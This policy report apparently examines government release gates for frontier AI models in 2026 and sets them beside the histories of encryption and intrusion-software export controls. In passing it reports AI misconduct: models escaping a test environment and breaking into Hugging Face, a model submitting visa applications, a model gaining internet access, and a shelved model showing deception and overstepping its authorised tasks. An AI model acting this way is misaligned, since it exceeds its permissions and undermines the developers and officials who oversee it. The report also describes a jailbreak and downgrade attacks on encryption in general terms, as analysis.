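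Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. CAISI's opinion matters because he named it as the office that does such assessments. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no review by other departments and said none was required. If CAISI did assess the jailbreak before the letter went out, its findings are not public.

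On the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this jailbreak was minor, but that doesn't settle who acted sensibly on the Friday. It was reasonable for officials who believed they had found a flaw in a dangerous model's safeguards to want it offline while they investigated, and for a company with hundreds of millions of users to want to know what the flaw was before shutting the model down. Governments also need a way to act when a company is wrong about the danger. The commentator thezvi largely sided with Anthropic in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, but warned that some company will one day insist that everything is fine and be badly wrong.

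An existing dispute between the administration and Anthropic made the episode harder to interpret. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors after the company refused to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Sacks denied that the dispute had any connection with the export control.

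Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that he had weighed the "diversion risks" and was satisfied with the safeguards, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, returning it first makes some sense if the concern was who could use the models, because it had a short list of known users, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

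Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days, in a letter that Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

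### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

Before Anthropic's case was over, the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology policy office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to roughly 20 customers.

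It is unclear how much say officials had over the list. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers first, which would amount to a veto. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which might have been no more than a courtesy. Even then, a company in OpenAI's position would have been unlikely to keep a customer that officials objected to.

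GPT-5.6 had not failed any known test. OpenAI said the model's most powerful version, Sol, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and stayed below the company's own risk threshold. The government's classified threshold was not due until August. OpenAI executives pointed out that the voluntary framework did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, a news article reposted by the University of Georgia. The company accepted the limits as a short-term step but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

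The administration approved a wide release on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and the public got the model two days later, after a delay of 13 days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the limited preview "bad news" when he announced it. On the day of the full release, he described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in comments to CNBC reported by Fortune (2026).

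### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, officials presented the framework that the executive order had called for at a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others. Companies had commented on an earlier draft, but officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version, so even the firms that took part are working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. The public's information about the framework comes from people who were briefed.

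By their account, a covered frontier model is one that is closed, has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't define "state-of-the-art" capabilities or national security risks. One source told Axios that the definition amounts to the government trusting companies to know when they are making a new frontier model. The executive order, by contrast, uses a measured threshold. The classified test may clarify the definition for people who are allowed to see it, but a developer without access can't tell whether its next model will be covered.

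Under the review, developers may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. During that time they must keep it in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*. Several officials from different agencies carry out the review, and they asked for models that are nearly ready to launch.

The limits on employees are unusual because most proposals for release gates don't cover what a company does with a model internally. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, connects these limits with a breach in July. OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But a review that starts when a model is almost finished would come too late to prevent such an accident. The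 framework also has no process for reporting these incidents to the public.

The framework exempts open-weight models, and reportedly adds that nothing in it should restrict them once they are out. A review in advance would matter most for these models because their release is the only kind that can't be reversed. There is a practical reason to exempt Chinese developers, who would have little cause to volunteer for an American security review, but it doesn't explain the exemption for American developers. Some companies that work with open weights are unhappy with the exemption because customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved. Officials told companies that they might extend the framework to open models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

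Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and point out that the document is still changing. National security is a good reason to hide the test but a weaker one for hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

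### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

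- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor who checks them independently
- a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The accord created no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

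A task force led by the director of national intelligence now oversees the accord. Its first action, in October, followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force then told developers to report such incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

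The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

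None of this is a release gate, because the accord has no capability threshold and a company could release its model the day after a damning audit without breaking any published term. The audits could still help a future gate, because they would give outsiders regular access to information that only developers now have.

### The developers' own pauses

Meanwhile, the companies continued to hold back models voluntarily. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A test of hacking skill alone would not have caught either problem.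 A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which met the company's highest threshold for cyber risk, so dangerous skills alone did not determine which models it held back.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an OpenAI model must now pass one review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release. The executive order barely covers internal use.

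Amodei announced a broader pause at Anthropic on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company will not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. It has also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted these measures.

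These decisions show that a developer can act quickly and on a wider range of evidence than a government test would cover. But Anthropic could end its pause whenever it decides its filters are good enough, and the pause does not bind its competitors.

### What officials had defined in advance

The table sets the executive order beside the two restrictions that the government actually imposed or requested in June.

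| Part of the gate | Executive Order 14409 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Planned release to trusted partners | Report of a jailbreak, two days after launch | White House request before launch |
| Test | Classified test of cyber capability | No published standard | No published standard |
| Who decides | NSA director designates the model | Commerce Secretary | White House offices made the request; the administration later approved release |
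| Consequence | Up to 30 days of government access, if the developer agrees | Licence for any foreign user; in practice, worldwide shutdown | Preview for about 20 customers |
| End | Government's head start expires; partner stage has no set end | Secretary's letters of 26 and 30 June | Approval on 7 July |

Of the rules in the table, only those in the order's column existed beforehand, and in June some of those were still only instructions to write a rule. The order was clearest about who would decide and how long the government could examine a model. For Fable 5, officials improvised all five parts. Commerce had an existing procedure for sending the letter, but Anthropic could not have learned from the order that a jailbreak could lead to a recall, how serious the jailbreak had to be, or what repair would be enough.

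The order was also designed for cases where the danger lies in a model's capability and the government finds it before release. In June, however, the government already knew about the capability, and the dispute was over whether the safeguards had failed after release. A scheme for closed models needs a rule for that situation too, because developers can withdraw these models and new jailbreaks will keep turning up.

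Officials did mention a rough capability threshold. One told Axios that the other models on the market did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. The official named no test for comparing models, though using a known model as the reference is reasonable. On AISI's short tasks, GPT-5.5 had scored about the same as Mythos Preview. Officials may have meant the newer Mythos 5, or other tests, and a developer trying to comply would need to know which.

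### Licensing or cooperation?

Many critics call the result a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest version of this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but points out that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, then waited for permission to release it. It expects any developer that gets a similar request to remember what happened to Anthropic. The centre also worries about favouritism, because officials can help choose in secret who gets the best models early.

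Critics on the other side of politics also see the arrangement as licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done.

The administration can answer that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, and that a developer who skips the review breaks no published rule. Officials say they turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to act. The companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. Government testers may find problems that the developer missed, and Anthropic had offered early access and joint testing well before June. OpenAI's 13-day wait was shorter than the 30 days in the order.

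Kessler's testimony makes it hard to read the order's pathway as purely voluntary. When a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now know what they risk by staying off the pathway, because his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict who gets a model. This was a polite threat from the official who would carry it out. A company may still cooperate gladly, but it can't assume that refusing has no consequences.

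An ordinary licensing system tells applicants what they must show and usually gives them some way to challenge a refusal. Developers in 2026 had neither, and open-weight developers were outside the framework altogether, so "licensing" is not quite the right word for it. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release, but they object to doing it by private letter. Anthropic asked for a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". The centre, which concedes that another administration might have acted much as this one did over Mythos, wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

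## What did export controls on encryption achieve?

The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for decades before lifting most of the restrictions in January 2000. The controls probably slowed the spread of encryption in everyday software. They did not keep strong encryption from capable foreign governments, and they left weaknesses in web security that researchers were still finding in 2015. The controls are a precedent for release gates because officials used a technical threshold, encryption key length, to decide which software could be exported.

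Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If the method has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try keys until one works, which is called a brute-force search.

### Encryption as a munition

US export law treated encryption software as a weapon by putting it on the Munitions List, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. The department could take as long as it liked to decide and could refuse on very general grounds, and no court could review its decision, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study for Congress.

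The Commerce Department kept a separate list for dual-use goods, and its rules were much easier on exporters. Commerce had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds to refuse, and might have to defend its decision before a judge. By law it also had to consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get an equivalent product from sources outside US control.

From 1992, mass-market software could move to the Commerce list if it used one of two approved encryption methods, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key, and if users could not alter the encryption. The State Department checked compliance with a "vector test". It sent the company test data and a random key, the company encrypted the data with its product, and the product qualified if the result matched the known answer.

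The 40-bit test was exact, but the National Research Council's committee could find no analytical basis for the number and thought it was most likely a political compromise. The State Department published the detailed conditions in a newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment.

Some buyers could get stronger products, an early form of trusted access. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, and American-controlled firms abroad usually got licences to use stronger products themselves. But officials had not written down the policy for American-controlled firms, and sellers often could not find out in advance whether a customer qualified. One multinational told the committee about a break-in at its customer-support office in China, in which intruders apparently copied computer files. The export rules had made it hard to install file encryption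 there because a Chinese company owned the site.

### From 40 bits to any length

President Clinton moved non-military encryption to the Commerce list in November 1996. The accompanying Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), barred Commerce from applying the usual foreign-availability rules, one of the list's main advantages, to encryption. The stated reason was that exports could do harm even where comparable products existed abroad.

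The Commerce Department then issued an interim rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), that let companies export products with 56-bit keys during a transition period. This was the key length used in the government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES). In return, companies had to commit to building or selling "recoverable" products and to helping set up the infrastructure for them. Such products give a third party, such as the police, a way to obtain the key. The government was therefore using the threshold to get companies to build recoverable products, as well as to keep strong encryption scarce.

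The bargain did not last. In 1998 the administration relaxed the rules on 56-bit products generally and retreated from the key-recovery requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In January 2000 it stopped using key length as the main test. Companies could now export encryption of any key length to non-government users in most countries after a technical review, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000). That October, Commerce dropped both the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and other customers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

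The remaining rules are much lighter. A standing permission, License Exception ENC, covers most commercial encryption products, although companies must first submit some of them for classification or review. Source code that anyone can download is largely exempt. In 2000 anyone who posted such code had to notify the government, but since 2021 this has been required only if the code uses non-standard cryptography.

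### Why the threshold aged

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, showed how weak the government's encryption standard, DES, had become. It built a machine from an ordinary PC and about 1,500 custom chips for less than $250,000. The machine found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. It tested an average of 88.8 billion keys a second, according to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998).

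The time needed to try every key is 2ⁿ/r, where n is the key length in bits and r is the number of keys tried per second. A 56-bit key has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. At a rounded speed of 90 billion keys a second, a full search takes:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 days |
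| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 90 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 440 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

An attacker should expect to find the key in about half these times, because a search succeeds halfway through on average. The table includes 90-bit keys because a group of cryptographers recommended at least that length in 1996 for data that had to stay secret for 20 years.

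People had broken keys at the 40-bit export limit well before EFF built its machine. In the summer of 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same a few months later with a single $83,000 graphics computer. By January 1997 the record for finding a 40-bit key was 3.5 hours, according to Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*.

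Faster chips were only part of the reason. In August 1995, a month after setting the challenge that Doligez solved, the programmer Hal Finney set another of the same kind, and a group of about 200 people solved it in 31.8 hours. Clayton puts their average speed at about 4.5 million keys a second, roughly five times Doligez's. Chips do not improve that quickly, so the group must have used more computers or better software. A regulator who had allowed only for faster chips would have overestimated how long the limit would last.

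Officials also tended to assume that attackers would use the wrong equipment. In June 1997 the FBI's director asked the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need to break one message. Crowell told the congressional hearing, "64 bits, 7,000 years." EFF's machine could have tried every 64-bit key in 6.5 years, for less than a tenth of the price. Crowell may well have been right about the Cray, but someone who wanted to break keys would have built custom chips instead. Testers make a similar mistake when they give an AI model poor tools and conclude that it can't carry out an attack.

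In 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener had already published a design for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key every 3.5 hours. EFF built its own machine partly because published designs like his had not changed the policy debate.

The National Research Council's committee foresaw that a fixed limit on key length would become outdated. It recommended letting companies export 56-bit DES freely and raising the limit from time to time, as Tech Monitor reported. This would have been a clear improvement on 40 bits, but two years later a small charity could break 56-bit keys too. If a limit has to be raised manually, users are exposed whenever an increase comes late.

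### What buyers abroad could get

Critics of the controls argued that foreigners could already buy strong encryption elsewhere, and their main evidence was a series of product counts. In December 1997 the firm Trusted Information Systems listed 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries. Eighteen months later a team at George Washington University counted 805 products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used methods stronger than DES (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*).

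The team found the products through web searches, trade magazines and appeals on mailing lists, so some of the increase may have come from looking harder. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. More importantly, we can't tell from a list of products how many people used them or how good they were. The National Research Council's committee had looked at brochures and manuals from the earlier survey and found some alarming designs, including a British product that accepted a single character as a key and an Israeli one that came with a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. But the committee said it had no reason to think American stand-alone products were any better, and Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average.

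The two sides also had different kinds of product in mind. The surveys counted mainly specialist security tools. In a study released in January 1996, Commerce and the NSA reported finding no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. A determined buyer abroad could therefore get strong encryption, while someone who wanted a word processor or a browser usually bought an American product with weak encryption or none.

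The German company Brokat filled that gap by selling banks stronger encryption than browsers from Netscape or Microsoft offered. Within four years it had half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American companies were losing sales of other software too. These figures come from a presidential advisory subcommittee's report, which Hoffman and colleagues reproduce.

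Free software was even harder to stop. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Later versions used a Swiss encryption method with 128-bit keys, far longer than the export limit. Argentina's Ministry of Justice distributed PGP, according to GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty*, a survey by civil-liberties groups. Free programs leave no sales records, so it is hard to say how many people outside the United States used PGP.

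The controls also treated paper and electronic copies differently. EFF published the full design of its DES machine, including the source code, as a printed book because putting it online might have been a crime. The publisher promoted the book as easy to scan, and volunteers soon scanned it and posted it on the web, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*. Meanwhile, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein was challenging the rules in court as a restriction on speech.

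Companies also had legal ways around the controls. An American firm could sell a program without encryption to a friendly company abroad, which then added the encryption and resold it. RSA Data Security, the American company that owned RC2 and RC4, announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software.

### What the delay bought

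The government had a better case than these failures suggest, because it never expected to stop encryption for good. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council's committee that they would inevitably lose some of their ability to intercept communications, but they wanted to postpone the loss. Licensing also let the government examine new products in detail and gave it some influence over their design. The White House (1996) stressed the danger that international criminal organisations could use encryption to threaten people in the United States and abroad.

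The strongest argument that the delay worked is that the controls kept encryption out of much of the software people used by default. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, few foreign companies sold software with encryption built in, and most people never add security that their software lacks. Supporters of the controls pointed out that a significant share of intercepted traffic was still unencrypted. The committee agreed that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption around the world.

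But the size of that impact is hard to judge. Few people in the United States used encryption either, although it was legal there, so lack of interest must explain some of the low use abroad. The controls also missed some of the most important intelligence targets. Major powers developed their own encryption, and the committee wrote that some foreign targets already used systems that were unbreakable in practice.

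Much of the evidence on what the extra years were worth to intelligence agencies is secret. The committee's judgement is the best public substitute because, as EFF noted, its members received security clearances to examine the government's claims. They still recommended relaxing the controls gradually, though not abolishing them. This suggests that the delay had real value, but that by 1996 the controls were doing more harm than the delay justified.

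The controls also left many Americans with weaker encryption. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and many found it too expensive to market and support separate versions for home and export. Netscape offered Americans a browser with strong encryption, but only as a boxed product. The downloadable version, whose encryption had to be weak enough to export, was far more popular because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped its Windows NT 4 operating system worldwide with 40-bit encryption. American customers could install something stronger, but the committee expected that many wouldn't bother.

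### Weak encryption that outlived the rules

The controls caused security problems long after 2000 because programmers had built weak "export-grade" options into the protocols that protect web traffic. Besides the 40-bit limit, the old rules had capped the numbers used to exchange keys at 512 bits. (This figure isn't directly comparable with the key lengths in the table, because attackers can break these numbers with mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possibility.) Many websites still accepted the export-grade options in 2015, mostly to stay compatible with old software.

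In March 2015, researchers announced the FREAK attack. Bugs in several major browsers, including Safari and Internet Explorer, let an attacker who could intercept a connection downgrade it to export-grade encryption and then break that encryption. Initially, 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, according to Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015). LWN pointed out that the NSA's own website was also affected.

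A related attack, Logjam, followed two months later, and this time the flaw was in the protocol itself. When a browser requests a secure connection, the attacker changes the request to specify export-grade encryption. The server sends back a weak 512-bit number with a digital signature. The signature doesn't cover the grade of encryption, so the attacker can pass the number off as part of a normal reply, and the browser accepts it. The attacker then works out the secret that protects the connection and can read or alter the traffic.

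Breaking an encrypted connection would normally take too long, but 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number, so the slowest calculations could be done once and reused. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) spent a week on those calculations, after which they could break each connection in about 70 seconds. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, their paper, found that 8.4% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable.

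Both attacks required control over the victim's connection, so they suited governments and skilled criminals better than amateurs. Browser makers issued fixes quickly. The export rules were only part of the cause, since nobody had to keep the weak options for fifteen years after the government stopped asking for them. But without the rules, programmers would have had little reason to add the weak options.

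Adrian and colleagues write that the original designers meant only the NSA to be able to break 512-bit keys. That advantage shrank as computers and methods improved. In 1999 a team needed more than seven months, 292 computers and a Cray to break a 512-bit key of the kind involved in FREAK. By the time of the Logjam work, the same job took about four days on one server.

### What carries over to AI models

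Regulators in the 1990s had a much better measure than AI regulators have now. Anyone can count the bits in a key, and the vector test gave the same answer every time, whereas a score for cyber-offence capability depends on the tasks, budget and tools used in the evaluation. The 40-bit limit still failed, because officials chose it without a clear basis and changed it too slowly. More accurate tests of AI models would reduce disputes about which side of a threshold a model is on, but someone would still have to justify the threshold and keep it up to date.

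Officials also claimed authority over general-purpose programs that contained no encryption but had a "socket" where users could plug in their own. The National Research Council notes that the regulations did not mention such programs. The officials' worry was reasonable, since users could add the encryption in minutes. An AI regulator has the same problem with scaffolding, which users can add to a model after release. A rule that covers everything a user might add would apply to many ordinary products.

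Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so restricting it left them exposed. A model that can write exploits may directly harm people who never chose to use it, so the case for delaying its release is stronger. But a delay would also hurt defenders, because the same skill is useful for defence.

The delay may be less useful for AI than it was for encryption. Intelligence agencies benefited whenever ordinary people did not bother to encrypt, even if determined users could easily find a good product. Someone planning a serious cyberattack is almost by definition determined, and will look for the best model available. Restricting release could still stop careless or unskilled attackers by making powerful models less convenient to obtain, but the encryption controls give little reason to expect it to stop foreign intelligence services.

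Once a single copy of PGP was abroad, anyone could reproduce it perfectly at almost no cost, and the same is true of open-weight models. The government can restrict access to a closed model in a way that was never possible with PGP, but rivals can still build an equivalent. Doing so is harder than writing an encryption program, which a small team could do from published methods, because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. Fewer countries can therefore supply a substitute, though Chinese developers already do.

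Foreign availability is also easier to check for AI models than it was for encryption. The surveys of the 1990s relied heavily on brochures, and Trusted Information Systems had obtained working copies of fewer than a tenth of the products on its list. An agency can run a foreign open-weight model on the same tasks as an American one. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the exploit behind the recall of Fable 5, a claim the government could have tested within days.

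Models that developers restrict for security are roughly equivalent to the weakened encryption products of the 1990s. The developer of a closed model can correct an excessive restriction for every user at once. Developers of open-weight models sometimes remove dangerous abilities before release. If they also remove useful defensive skills, the weaker version may stay in other companies' products for years.

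## What did export controls on hacking tools teach?

In December 2013, 41 countries agreed to control exports of tools for breaking into computers. They meant to target spyware, but their definition also covered tools and information that security researchers use every day. Negotiators took four years to agree on exemptions, and the United States did not apply the controls until 2022. This is the closest precedent in subject to gating AI models by cyber-offence capability.

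### The 2013 definition

The countries belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has coordinated export controls on weapons and dual-use goods since 1996. Members change the shared control lists by consensus, but each decides for itself which exports to license. Russia is a member, and agreeing on new entries has reportedly become harder since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine (Bromley and Maletta, 2025, *Export Controls and Spyware*, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute).

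Spyware lets an outsider secretly monitor, and sometimes control, a phone or computer. After the Arab Spring of 2011, news reports revealed that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments accused of serious human-rights violations. Wassenaar members responded in 2013 by adding two entries to their export control list. One covered systems that collect internet traffic, search it for particular people and map their contacts. It applied only to products that performed every listed function and drew relatively few complaints.

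The other entry concerned "intrusion software", which has to meet both parts of a definition:

- Its makers specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures.
- It extracts or changes data on the device, or it diverts a program from its normal path so that the program runs instructions from outside.

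The entry controlled products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technical knowledge needed to develop intrusion software. It did not control the intrusion software itself.

The definition describes what most serious exploits do, whoever writes them. Running an outsider's instructions is also the final milestone in the AI test ExploitBench. To prove that a flaw is serious, a researcher often has to defeat one of a modern program's countermeasures. Explaining the resulting exploit to a foreign software maker could count as an export of controlled technology. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, had a similar problem with their tools, because the definition did not depend on whether the computer's owner had agreed to the attack.

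### The American proposal

The US Commerce Department published its version in May 2015, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). It would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, and it expressly covered penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities.

Officials promised to look favourably on exports to many American subsidiaries abroad, some of their commercial partners, and the governments of four close allies, but they would presume against exporting any product with zero-day or rootkit capability (a rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine). This presumption worked much like a capability threshold, since it depended on what the product could do. But a company testing whether it could withstand a skilled attacker may need a product with those abilities.

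US export law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. A security company might therefore have needed a licence before an employee could discuss that technology with a foreign colleague.

The bureau did not expect much disruption. It already controlled most of these products as encryption and planned to issue broad licences, though it admitted it did not know the rule's impact and asked for public comments. It received almost 300. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters said that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that licensing would burden legitimate business, and that the control on technical knowledge could cripple security research. Privacy International, a critic of the surveillance trade, also warned in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*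 that the text lacked strong and clear protections for research.

### The exemptions of 2017

Much of the trouble came from the text that all the Wassenaar members had agreed, which the US government could not fix by amending its own proposal. American negotiators sought changes to that text in 2016 and 2017, and in December 2017 the members published a narrower version. It concentrated on "command and control" products, which operators use to direct intrusion software, and excluded basic software updates. Most importantly, it exempted technical knowledge that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure (finding and reporting flaws) or for responding to a cyberattack.

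This exemption depends on purpose. A researcher can send a description of an exploit to the software's maker without a licence, but may need one to sell the same description to a spyware company.

The members did not expressly exempt penetration-testing tools or exploits, and Bromley and Maletta report signs that some governments now use the entry to require export licences for the more advanced ones. There is a reasonable case for this, because attackers can repurpose some testing tools, but it means that a control aimed at spyware still covers part of the defensive trade.

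### License Exception ACE

The US rule came out in October 2021 and was due to take effect in January 2022. Mohawk Global's *Interim rule for new cybersecurity export controls delayed to March* reports that the government postponed it to 7 March. The rule begins with a technical list, as the 2015 proposal did. It then adds a standing permission, License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send listed items to most countries without applying for a licence. Whether ACE is available depends on the country, the recipient and the purpose.

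Suppose an American company wants to export a penetration-testing product that is on the list. The table gives the result for several customers. Under the 2015 proposal, the company would have needed a licence for all of them.

| Customer and purpose | Does the exporter need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Private company in Germany, testing its own network | No |
| Private bank in China, testing its own network | No, because banks are among the favoured users |
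| Private software company in China, responding to a cyberattack | No |
| The same software company, for general use | Yes |
| Chinese government agency, for any purpose | Yes |
| Any customer who the exporter has reason to know will attack systems without their owners' permission | Yes |

ACE also largely solved the problem of sharing technology with foreign colleagues, because its limits on private users in countries such as China do not apply to foreigners who receive the technology inside the United States. The Commerce Secretary's June 2026 letter to Anthropic was much stricter, since it covered even the company's own foreign staff.

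The bureau expected the final rule to have minimal impact. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), a law firm's analysis, was less optimistic, calling ACE "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of exports. Both views could be right if most exporters never handle a listed item, but those who do must investigate each customer. A company selling expensive security tools can probably manage that, but it is much harder for an AI developer whose service is open to anyone.

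US export rules do not cover published software or technical knowledge. This protects open research, but it also means the recipient tests do not apply to an attack tool that anyone can download.

### Licences, refusals and gaps

The best figures on how governments used the controls come from the European Union, which adopted the Wassenaar entries into its own law. Bromley and Maletta compiled these figures for 2015 to 2022. Licences for intrusion-software systems ranged from 7 to 25 a year, although the 2022 figure counts applications instead of licences granted. In 2017, the only year for which their table breaks refusals down by product, member states granted 16 licences for these systems and refused 13, a refusal rate of about 45%, compared with about 11% for phone-interception equipment.

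The controls stopped some sales. It is unclear from the figures whether governments were blocking spyware or penetration-testing tools, because both may fall under the same heading. The figures are also incomplete, because only 14 member states supplied data for 2022.

Licensing did not always prevent questionable exports either. Bromley and Maletta cite a report that the Greek government admitted licensing the company Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. They still conclude that export controls and sanctions have produced "significant results", partly because licence applications give governments a record of who is selling what to whom.

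A narrow technical definition caused a different problem. At least 15 companies in the EU make digital forensics tools, which police use to extract data from seized phones and computers, yet member states reported only two licence applications for them in 2021 and 2022. Bromley and Maletta suggest that some companies may be selling products that fall just short of the technical standards on the control list. AI developers could likewise release models that fall just below a capability threshold.

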